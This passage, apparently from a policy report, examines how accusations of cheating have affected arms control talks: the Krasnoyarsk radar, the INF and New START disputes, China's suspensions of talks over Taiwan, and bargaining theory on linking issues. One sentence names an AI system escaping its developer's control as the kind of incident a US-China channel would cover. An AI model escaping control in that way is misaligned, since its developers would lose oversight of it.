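Without inspectors, governments have to decide how much evidence justifies an accusation. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, told Tucker that "the world is not a courtroom" and that waiting for proof of yellow rain would have endangered more people. Tucker proposed a lower standard of evidence for expressing concern or requesting an inspection than for asking other countries to punish a violator. By the lower standard, the United States had good reason to question Moscow about Sverdlovsk in 1980, even though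 its evidence was circumstantial. Haig could also have asked for an investigation of the refugees' reports in 1981, but he had too little evidence to present Soviet toxin warfare as established fact.

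## Accusations of nuclear treaty violation, from the Krasnoyarsk radar to New START

The Biological Weapons Convention gave its members no regular, private place to argue about cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union created a commission for this purpose for nuclear arms in 1972, and later missile treaties included similar ones. These commissions settled many small disputes but none of the three large ones that followed, which concerned a Soviet radar, a Russian cruise missile and inspections under the New START treaty. The Soviet Union eventually gave up the radar, and the two countries later signed a new treaty. The other two disputes each ended with the loss of the treaty involved, though the accusations only partly explain those losses.

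### The commission of 1972

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Each country used satellites and other remote equipment, not inspectors, to check the other's compliance. That December, they set up the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with any suspicious activity they saw.

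Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and a staff of advisers. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. On the American side, a complaint began when intelligence analysts noticed something odd. A committee of several agencies studied the evidence, and the president decided whether to raise it, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

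The commission met in private, and its rules barred it from publishing its proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told the senators that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders declared it a violation. He also said the commission had discussed sensitive issues without exposing intelligence sources. Graybeal said Washington could still publish the results if it thought that was in the American interest, and officials briefed several committees of Congress.

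One complaint concerned the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking ballistic missiles during test flights. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air defense radars against missiles, because a country could otherwise turn its air defenses into a hidden missile defense. When the Americans raised the matter, the Soviets denied any such test and said the treaty allowed radars to monitor safety at a test range. The activity stopped soon afterward, without the Soviets having to admit anything.

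The Soviets also complained that shelters the Americans put over missile silos during construction blocked the view from Soviet satellites. The United States said the shelters only kept out bad weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. By then the Americans had raised eight issues and the Soviets six. Graybeal knew of only one clear Soviet breach, a delay in dismantling 41 old launchers, and the Soviets had acknowledged it before the Americans could bring it up.

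### A radar in the wrong place

In 1983 American satellites spotted two ten-story buildings near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that housed a large radar still under construction. Cloud and long winter nights had delayed its discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

The ABM Treaty allowed new early warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the Krasnoyarsk radar was almost 3,000 miles from the northeastern border it faced. A radar on the border can warn of an attack, but one deep inland can also track warheads toward their targets and help interceptors hit them. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Nitze and Timbie reminded Secretary of State George Shultz in 1988 that large radars took longer to build than any other part of a missile defense. A country that built them in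 advance could put together a nationwide defense before its rival could respond.

Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Any country with a satellite could see where it stood and which way it faced, but its purpose was open to dispute while it remained switched off.

American conservatives wanted Reagan to make an issue of suspected Soviet treaty violations. In August 1983 the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* complained that the administration had been "strangely silent." Congress asked for a report on Soviet compliance, and Reagan sent one on January 23, 1984. It covered seven suspected violations, including the Krasnoyarsk radar and the use of toxins in Asia. He attached no penalty, and eight days later he promised to "leave no stone unturned" in seeking cuts to nuclear arsenals.

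Nuclear talks had already stopped when Reagan's report came out, so the report could not disrupt them. The Soviet Union had walked out of the intermediate-range talks on November 23, 1983, two months earlier, as it had warned it would if new American missiles arrived in Europe. In December, Soviet negotiators ended a round of talks on strategic weapons without agreeing on a date for the next. The two sides resumed talks in March 1985, while Reagan was still accusing the Soviet Union of cheating.

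Moscow continued to deny the violation. In December 1985 the official news agency Tass dismissed Reagan's latest list of charges as an "anti-Soviet song and dance," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*. Soviet officials were more honest with each other. The arms control adviser Vitaly Katayev wrote in a note of December 24, 1986, later published by the National Security Archive, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward. Another Soviet paper in the same collection, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, answered the charge by pointing to a new American radar at Thule in Greenland.

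The dispute did not stop the two countries from reaching an agreement on other weapons. Reagan (1987) repeated the accusations that March in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*. In September the Soviets let American congressmen tour the radar, a secret military site. In December Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.

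Reagan accused the Soviets of cheating, but he could defend signing this treaty with them because it let inspectors visit missile sites. His distrust seems to have led to stricter terms rather than a refusal to negotiate. The inspections soon turned up new problems, but in December 1988 Reagan reported that the Soviets had resolved or were resolving them.

### How Washington tied the next treaty to the radar

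The two countries were also negotiating START, a treaty to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. In August 1988 they met in Geneva to review the ABM Treaty, and Reagan decided to use the meeting to press the Soviets about the radar. In *National Security Decision Directive 312*, he told his negotiators that even completely halting construction would not be enough. On August 31 the U.S. government announced that the radar made it "impossible to conclude any future arms agreements" on strategic weapons or missile defense. It also threatened to declare a material breach, a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend its own obligations.

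This was a clear but limited case of linkage. Reagan refused to conclude a new treaty but continued the START talks. His demand was also narrow, since Moscow could meet it by tearing down one radar, whereas Henry Kissinger's linkage policy had tied arms talks to Soviet conduct in other parts of the world.

At first, in July 1988, the Soviets offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That commitment would have constrained the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for missile defenses in space. The Americans did not want to make a concession in exchange for something the treaty already required the Soviets to do.

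At the August review, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov first offered to tear down the radar in exchange for a joint statement, but later said he had no authority to do so. An American negotiator called this "a curious performance" in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*. The Soviet delegation complained that the Americans had reduced the review to a single demand.

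Much of the remaining dispute was about pride. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the Americans were determined to make the Russians "lose face." But two American officials, Nitze and Timbie, tried to make it easier for the Soviets by proposing that they destroy the two antennas and the buildings that held them but keep other parts of the site, such as the power supply. In return, the two governments would jointly state that they were satisfied with the ABM Treaty. Gorbachev instead proposed turning the radar into an international space center, which would have left it standing.

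George H. W. Bush kept up the demand after becoming president in 1989. That September, the Soviets agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. In October, their foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Bush and Gorbachev signed START in July 1991.

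Bush (1991), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, credited American insistence on strict compliance. The record partly supports him, because the Soviets dropped their conditions over 14 months while the American demand hardly changed. But Gorbachev was also admitting to other Soviet misdeeds when no treaty depended on it. The radar had also become a burden because Moscow wanted the ABM Treaty to restrain American missile defenses, and Shevardnadze pointed out the contradiction of fighting to preserve a treaty while breaking it. American pressure probably did more to get the radar completely dismantled than to produce the confession.

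### Whether private commissions buried violations

In 1985 Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called the private commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept." Halsted, who had been a spokesman for the US arms control agency until 1981, replied in *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record* that the commission had resolved all 14 complaints of its first seven years to both sides' satisfaction. He also said that Weinberger had ordered the American commissioner to accuse the Soviets in the commission but not to explore the disputed practices with them.

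If Halsted was right about the order, the commission's poor results in the 1980s are weak evidence of how well it could have worked. Others blamed publicity. Pringle, in *Reagan’s accusations could destroy S.A.L.T. Treaty*, wrote in 1983 that the administration was abandoning a decade of successful private settlement. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, argues that public talk of cheating made useful dialogue in the commission harder. Still, in June 1985, between two of Reagan's public reports, the commissioners signed understandings on the ABM Treaty and on reducing the risk of nuclear war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*.

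Weinberger had a point about Krasnoyarsk, since the United States raised the radar in the commission for more than five years without resolving the dispute. The commission worked best when the accused government could quietly stop what it was doing, as the Soviets did with the SA-5 radar. The Krasnoyarsk radar was a ten-story building, which was much harder to remove quietly. Publicity alone did not work either, since Reagan publicly accused the Soviets for more than four years before they offered to dismantle the radar.

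The distillation dispute of 2026 is more like the SA-5 case. If American officials could show their evidence in private, the Chinese government could tell its companies to stop querying American models and still deny that they had ever copied any. Private talks would not help if Chinese officials thought the Americans would publicly describe the result as a confession.

### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty had its own compliance commission, the Special Verification Commission. The most serious dispute under the treaty began in July 2014, when the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range. In early 2017, American officials said Russia had begun to deploy it.

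Washington privately gave Russia information about the missile but kept the details from the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). A White House official first publicly identified it as the 9M729 on November 29, 2017, RFE/RL (2017) reported. Russia acknowledged the missile but said the treaty did not cover it because its range did not exceed 500 kilometers. Moscow made its own accusations, including that American missile defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

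For more than two years, neither the United States nor Russia took their dispute over the INF Treaty to the treaty's commission. In October 2016, the United States asked for a meeting. *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif, 2016) reports that the commission met in Geneva on November 15 and 16, for the first time since 2003. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had also inherited Soviet obligations under the treaty, sent delegations. Both sides presented their complaints but made no progress.

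On December 8, 2017, the Trump administration announced that it would start research on a missile of its own and prepare sanctions. The INF Treaty allowed research as long as nobody tested the missile in flight. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, warned that sanctions could derail the next commission meeting, according to TASS's *New US sanctions likely to derail SVC’s meeting on INF Treaty* (2017). But Russia and the United States both attended the Geneva session that month, as Belarus.by reported. Russia evidently preferred to keep the forum, where it could also press its complaints against the United States.

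The commission could have helped settle the range question. The Moscow Times (2018) published a proposal that Russia use it to show that the missile could not fly more than 500 kilometers. But it is hard to use a parked missile to demonstrate its range, which depends on fuel, engine and payload. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, finally explained the American case. He said Russia had tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had then tested the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher, apparently to make it look legal. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's container and launcher to foreign officers. American officials stayed away and said a display could not prove the range.

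By then Trump had announced that he would leave the treaty. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, Russia did the same, and the American withdrawal took effect on August 2.

The accusation was the official reason for withdrawing, and probably a real one, since the Obama administration had made the same charge while trying to save the treaty. But Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. In 2007, Vladimir Putin had made a similar complaint about Russia's neighbors. Neither leader wanted the treaty enough to give up much for it. The damage did not immediately spread to other agreements, and inspections under New START continued until the pandemic.

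### New START and the war in Ukraine

New START took effect in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and a Bilateral Consultative Commission handled complaints.

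In early February 2021, days before New START was due to expire, Joe Biden and Putin extended it for five years. American agencies had recently called Russia the likely source of the SolarWinds hack, and Biden objected to the poisoning and imprisonment of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He kept these disputes separate from the extension, which was easy because the extension required no new concessions, Putin wanted it, and neither government was then accusing the other of exceeding the treaty's limits.

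The United States and Russia had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused. It said that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching American bases, which Washington denied. In November, *New New START or New Finish?* (Lewis and Stein, 2022) asked how inspections could work during a conventional war. The treaty's commission was due to meet in Cairo late that month to discuss the problem, but Russia called off the meeting the day before.

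On January 31, 2023, the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating New START by refusing both inspections and a meeting of the treaty's commission. Three weeks later, Putin suspended Russia's participation. The accusation probably did not prompt the suspension, since Russia had already stopped the inspections and meetings, and Putin gave other reasons. He blamed the West for seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" and for helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. He was unwilling to let Americans inspect nuclear bases while the United States was arming Ukraine.

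Russia and the United States both promised to keep observing New START's numerical limits, but they stopped exchanging data about their forces, so neither could properly check the other's compliance. The United States later concluded that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Before 2022, American inspectors could have counted the warheads on selected missiles. Without those inspections, the United States could not test its suspicion, and Russia could not easily disprove it.

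In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year, without verification. Trump said the offer "sounds like a good idea to me," but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two countries with no binding limit on their strategic weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump called for a new treaty instead.

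Accusations do not seem to have been the main American reason for letting the treaty lapse. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, said with China in mind that a treaty "with only one nuclear power" was no longer appropriate, RFE/RL reported. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* noted that by 2030 China could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States, depending on how it organizes its forces.

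Russia also practices linkage. In June 2026 Ryabkov said full talks on nuclear stability would require, among other things, a change in American policy toward Russia, according to Kartashov (2026) in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the Russian government's newspaper. In October he said the only arms control dialogue with the United States was occasional meetings between officials at international events, the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported.

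On November 20 Ryabkov said a meeting of Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping in China could be a starting point, but he saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well (RIA Novosti, 2026). The talks have therefore ended in practice, though both governments still speak of reviving them.

### Why only one dispute led to a new treaty

Good evidence can only help if the accused government cares about being believed, so better proof did not always produce a better outcome. The radar was visible from space, so the Soviet denials looked weaker every year. The 9M729's range was not visible, and Washington kept its best evidence secret for years, so Russia could deny the charge with few consequences. Russia's refusal of New START inspections was the clearest violation of the three. Moscow announced it, so nobody had to prove it, but the treaty still collapsed.

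How much the accused government wanted the treaty mattered more. Gorbachev wanted START and wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty, so Reagan and Bush had something to withhold. By 2018 Russia had little use for the INF Treaty, so Trump's threat to leave it was weak. Putin did value New START's limits, as his 2025 offer shows, but not enough to readmit inspectors during the war in Ukraine. The condition for cooperation was also much harder to meet in 2026, when Russia, the accused, wanted a change in American foreign policy, than in 1988, when the United States, the accuser, wanted one radar removed.

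How close the violation came to the treaty's central purpose also mattered. The ABM Treaty was meant to prevent nationwide missile defenses, and one unfinished radar did not amount to such a defense. The Soviet Union could return to compliance by demolishing it. The 9M729 missile, if the Americans were right, was a weapon of the kind the INF Treaty had abolished, and the United States had little reason to go without such missiles while Russia deployed them. New START fell between these cases. Russia's refusal of inspections did not breach the treaty's limits on weapons, and both countries could go on observing those limits for three years. But each had to rely on its own satellites and the other's assurances, which were easy to let lapse when the treaty expired.

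## Talks that China broke off over Taiwan, 2022 to 2024

China has halted talks on shared dangers for reasons unrelated to any accusation, much as Russia suspended New START mainly because of the war in Ukraine rather than Washington's accusations of cheating. In August 2022, China broke off military and other talks after an American politician visited Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that China claims as its territory. In July 2024, it broke off arms control talks over US weapons sales to the island. Between these two breaks, in February 2023, the United States accused China of spying with a balloon, and both governments withdrew from planned or proposed contacts.

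### Eight measures after Pelosi's visit

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on August 2 and 3, 2022, despite Chinese warnings. Two days later China published a list of eight countermeasures, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It canceled three kinds of military talks:

- talks between theater commanders, who direct each country's forces in a region
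- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a regular meeting of defense officials
- meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, which aims to keep encounters at sea safe

It also suspended cooperation in five other areas:

- climate change
- illegal drugs
- transnational crime
- legal assistance in criminal cases
- the return of illegal immigrants

China said Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan was "seriously undermining China's sovereignty and territorial integrity," according to DW's *China imposes sanctions on Nancy Pelosi after Taiwan visit* (2022). The Biden administration had not arranged the trip and could not forbid it, but China still held Washington responsible.

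Of the talks listed, the maritime meetings were the most like AI safety talks, because they were meant to prevent accidents that neither side wanted. China canceled them the day after it began large military exercises around Taiwan, when an accident was more likely than usual. It evidently cared more about showing its anger than about the protection the meetings offered.

The climate talks resumed first. Biden and Xi agreed to restart them when they met in Bali in November 2022, a little over three months after China had suspended them. The American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, met his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia that month, but the three military talks that China had canceled did not resume.

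Biden and Xi restored the military talks when they met at Woodside in November 2023, 15 months after the break. Defense officials met in January 2024 and the maritime group in April, but the theater commanders did not speak until September, more than two years after China canceled their talks. The presidents also agreed at Woodside to resume the cooperation on drugs that China had suspended. In return, the United States took a Chinese police laboratory off its export blacklist.

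The dispute over Taiwan explains why the military talks stopped, but it explains less well why they took so long to resume. In March 2023 China appointed a new defense minister, Li Shangfu, whom the United States had sanctioned in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. China refused to let him meet Austin in Singapore that June while the sanctions remained. Xi dismissed Li in October, which removed that obstacle shortly before the Woodside summit. The balloon affair was also a factor in the delay.

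### The balloon and the postponed visit

In late January and early February 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. American officials said it was trying to watch strategic sites, while China called it a stray "civilian airship" for weather research, according to Boise State Public Radio's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023). The United States had photographs of the balloon's antennas and later recovered its wreckage. In June the Pentagon said the balloon had not collected intelligence while over the country, which left open whether China had built it to spy.

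The United States, which accused China of flying a spy balloon over its territory, was the first to withdraw from talks. On February 3, 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing shortly before he was due to leave. A U.S. fighter jet shot the balloon down the next day, and within hours Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined. Its Defense Ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue and had violated international norms, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). The ministry was objecting to the shooting, so the refusal is poor evidence of how China reacts to an accusation alone.

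Washington's penalties were modest. It postponed Blinken's visit and put six Chinese companies and institutes on an export blacklist. Blinken met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks after the balloon fell, and reached Beijing on June 18. By then the American accusation had delayed one visit by four and a half months, while the military talks that China had canceled over Pelosi's trip to Taiwan were still on hold. *Blinken in Beijing* (Zhang, 2023) reports that China also rejected a military crisis hotline at the time of Blinken's visit.

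### Nuclear talks and weapons for Taiwan

American and Chinese officials met in Washington on November 6, 2023, to discuss nuclear arms control. The Americans wanted a second round, but by the following summer they were complaining that China had declined. On July 17, 2024, Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, confirmed that China would "hold off discussion" of further consultations. He said continued arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere," but talks could resume if the United States respected China's "core interests" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024).

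Between the November meeting and Lin's statement, the United States had announced four arms packages for Taiwan worth just over $1 billion in total, two of them in June, according to figures in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024). Congress had also approved $2 billion in military financing for the island. The State Department replied that China's decision "undermines strategic stability."

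The arms sales to Taiwan may not have been the only reason China broke off the talks. In January 2024 a White House official was already urging Beijing to respond to American ideas for reducing nuclear risks, SpaceWar reported, six months before China publicly blamed the sales. Washington had also been arming Taiwan for decades. In August 2023 it offered the island $80 million under a program normally reserved for sovereign states, and China still attended the November meeting.

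China may have had little interest in the talks. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing cares more about building a force able to retaliate and keeping it secret than about reducing risks with Washington. If so, Taiwan gave China a respectable reason to avoid a discussion it didn't want.

China did not extend the break to AI. It was still planning a second round of AI talks that August, and in November it reached the Lima understanding on AI and nuclear weapons with the United States. Days later, Wei's eventual successor, Dong Jun, refused to meet Austin in Laos, and China again blamed arms sales to Taiwan. In *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, Robertson (2024) reports that this was the first breakdown of the defense talks in a year.

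The nuclear consultations have not formally resumed, although officials met quietly on the sidelines of international gatherings in 2026 and discussed an American allegation that China had set off a small nuclear explosion in June 2020. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that a State Department official repeated the charge at a UN event on October 8, in a presentation that diplomats called "confrontational." A week later, according to Sputnik, China's embassy in Washington said that consultations were possible if the United States respected China's key interests, which was essentially the condition Lin had set in 2024.

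On November 19 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps toward limiting arsenals or managing the risks. If the talks take place, they will end a break that had lasted 28 months at the time of the announcement. The testing accusation concerned the subject of the talks but did not prevent the announcement.

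China may have been more willing to talk because its complaint about Taiwan had eased. A $14 billion arms package was still on hold in late September, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip" with China.

### Calls that went unanswered

China has also withheld contact during emergencies, even though the two countries had communication lines for them. The record below draws on the Fortune article and Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026). The count of George W. Bush's attempts comes from Michael Green, who worked for him, in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

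| Year | Crisis | Attempt to talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US planes bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refuses Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and a US spy plane collide | China's foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador; Bush tries 12 times to reach Jiang |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | The phone rings unanswered; the two sides talk about 24 hours later |
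| 2020 | China fears a US attack before the American election | General Mark Milley gets through and reassures his counterpart |
| 2022 | Pelosi visits Taiwan | Austin and Milley cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down the balloon | Wei declines Austin's call |

The equipment for calls between the Chinese and American defense ministries worked. Under a 2008 agreement, either ministry can request a call over an encrypted line, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. David Sedney, who negotiated the agreement for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. When Americans raised anything more sensitive, he said, the staff promised to check with their leaders, and "nothing would happen."

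Part of the explanation is how China makes decisions. Freeman and McFarland write that officials below the top leadership avoid talking to Americans until the leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. A written message might suit that system better than a phone call, since a junior official could confirm receiving it without replying. But Chinese officials also object to crisis lines on principle.

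### Seatbelts for speeders

China objects that crisis lines make it safer for the United States to do things China wants it to stop, such as patrolling close to China's coast with ships and aircraft. If both militaries can quickly sort out a collision, the patrols become less risky and the United States has less reason to end them. Chinese critics compare crisis lines to seatbelts for speeding drivers, who may then drive even faster.

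Tan Kefei, a Defense Ministry spokesperson, made a similar argument when Austin sought contact in 2021. He said Washington should not claim to want a hotline "while it keeps boosting its military presence" in the region, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, complained that Americans want China to protect their security "when they challenge China," Asia Times reported. A month after the balloon affair, Foreign Minister Qin Gang applied the argument to U.S.-China relations as a whole. He said that if the United States kept speeding down the wrong path, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing," according to The Washington Times (2023).

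The argument has some logic, because fear of an accident can restrain a military. But the danger has to be real to restrain American pilots, so the policy requires China to accept a higher risk of a clash that could kill its own people too. China also makes exceptions. In 2020 it welcomed Milley's call because it feared an attack and wanted to know what the Americans intended. It seems to use a crisis line when it needs reassurance and refuse when it thinks the United States wants to escape the consequences of its own actions.

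This objection would apply less easily to the AI incident channel agreed in 2026, because the channel is for incidents such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, rather than American patrols near China's coast. Chinese leaders could still leave a warning unanswered if it came during a dispute over Taiwan.

China is much more willing to negotiate crisis hotlines than to use them. Freeman and McFarland observe that China has routinely returned to such negotiations after a crisis, partly to repair relations. The Chinese and US militaries' crisis communication group met for the fourth time on November 2 and 3, 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Two weeks later, the two governments still had not finished the memorandum they had promised in September. The Russian magazine Profil, citing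 the South China Morning Post, blamed the delay on disagreements within the American administration.

### Taiwan compared with accusations about technology

China treats some safety talks as something it can withhold. In 2022 and 2024 it announced that it was doing so, and both times it said Washington was responsible for restoring them. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, complained to the Senate in 2023 that China opened and closed military channels to show whether it was pleased. The United States did something similar when it postponed Blinken's visit, but China has done so more often and for longer.

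China seems to suspend talks more reliably over Taiwan than over accusations about technology. It had also suspended military exchanges in 2008 and 2010 over large arms sales to Taiwan. Of the American accusations about hacking and AI, only the 2014 indictments led it to suspend talks. In September 2026, four days after American agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of distillation, Kyodo News cited anonymous sources as saying that China had told Washington it would cancel Xi's visit if the United States approved new arms for Taiwan before the trip (carried by the Straits Times as *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales*, 2026). China is not known to have made any such threat over the distillation charge.

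Most of the disputes over Taiwan involved actions, while most of the accusations were only words, which weakens the comparison. A visit by the Speaker or a shipment of drones changes something China cares about, whereas an advisory about distillation mostly embarrasses a few companies. The 2014 indictments were also actions, so China may be reacting to what the United States does, on both Taiwan and technology.

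Disputes over Taiwan do not always stop talks. In December 2025 the United States announced its largest arms package for the island, worth $11 billion. China reacted angrily, but Xi still received Trump in Beijing five months later and agreed to start AI talks. The pattern could easily be a coincidence of timing, since there are only a handful of breaks to compare and each involved a different mix of summits and penalties. If Trump approves the $14 billion package while the AI dialogue is under way, China's response will show whether AI talks are as vulnerable to disputes over Taiwan as military talks have been.

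## Arguments and research on accusing a government while negotiating with it

A government that believes a rival is misusing AI can raise the accusation during safety talks, raise it elsewhere or keep quiet. Official AI talks are too new for scholars to have tested which works best, but they have studied how linking issues changes a negotiation and what happens when one government publicizes another's violations. Their findings help in judging what officials and analysts now claim about the US-China dialogue.

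### Linkage from Kissinger to bargaining theory

When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, the Soviet Union wanted talks on limiting nuclear missiles. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, so they delayed the talks to get it. Kissinger thought the Soviets should not enjoy cooperation where it suited them while causing trouble elsewhere. The help did not come that year, and the talks opened in November anyway.

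The Soviet Union could also have practiced linkage in May 1972, when Nixon mined the harbors of its ally North Vietnam two weeks before he was due in Moscow to sign the first missile agreements. The Soviet leaders received him anyway, evidently because they wanted the agreements more than they wanted to punish him.

Congress then tried its own linkage, with a trade law that took effect in January 1975 and made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on letting Jews and others emigrate. Moscow rejected the trade agreement that month, though it also resented a low limit on American loans. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

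Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known linkages were attempts to use bargaining power on one issue to gain concessions on another. Nixon did this when he tied the return of Okinawa, an island under American occupation, to limits on Japanese textile exports. But Tollison and Willett also argued that linkage can benefit both sides, as trade does, because each government gives way on the issue it cares about less.

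*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) showed that adding an issue to a negotiation can also shrink or destroy the zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the United States and China each score possible agreements, where zero is the score for no agreement. Each accepts anything above zero and refuses anything below it. The scores are invented only to show the logic.

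| Proposal | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China stops distillation | +5 | −2 | China refuses |
| The United States relaxes chip controls | −2 | +5 | The United States refuses |
| Both of these together | +3 | +3 | Both accept |
| Incident channel | +1 | +1 | Both accept |
| Incident channel, and China stops distillation | +6 | −1 | China refuses |

Neither government would make its concession on distillation or chips without getting something in return, but each gains 3 if they trade, so linking the two issues creates a deal. The incident channel needs no linkage, because both sides gain from it. If the United States insists on adding distillation, China's gain of 1 becomes a loss of 1, China refuses, and both sides lose the channel.

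A threat can change the result. Suppose the United States says it will impose sanctions that would set China back by 3 unless China accepts the last proposal. China would lose 1 by accepting and 3 by refusing, so it accepts. But if the United States imposes the sanctions first and would keep them whatever China did, China would lose 4 by accepting and 3 by refusing, so it refuses. This is roughly the difference between the threatened sanctions of 2015, which China could still prevent by negotiating, and the indictments of 2014, which it could not.

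Real governments don't know how the other side scores each outcome, and they may misjudge their own scores. China might refuse a deal that would leave it better off, to avoid inviting another threat. It also denies that its companies have copied American models, so it would have difficulty promising to make them stop. Sebenius warned that unforeseen connections between issues and the organizations involved can upset such calculations, and Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, noted that linkage also makes negotiating more costly. In the United States, the Treasury leads the AI talks while the Commerce Department administers chip controls, so the government would need to reach an internal agreement before it could trade one issue for the other.

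### How publishing a violation can spread it

The political scientists Carnegie and Carson argued in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that exposing violations can weaken a rule as well as strengthen it. Many scholars assume that exposure strengthens a rule, because other countries can then shame or punish the violator. In Carnegie and Carson's account, however, countries that learn how common cheating is may expect less disgrace if they cheat too, and a country that learns its neighbor is building a forbidden weapon may want one for protection.

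In one formal model, a government has broken a rule, a second might break it too, and a third, which wants to preserve the rule, has secret evidence of the violation. The third government should publish the evidence if exposure would make the violator stop, because the second would then have no reason to follow. It should also publish if the second would obey the rule regardless. It should hide the evidence only when the violator won't stop and the second is likely to copy it.

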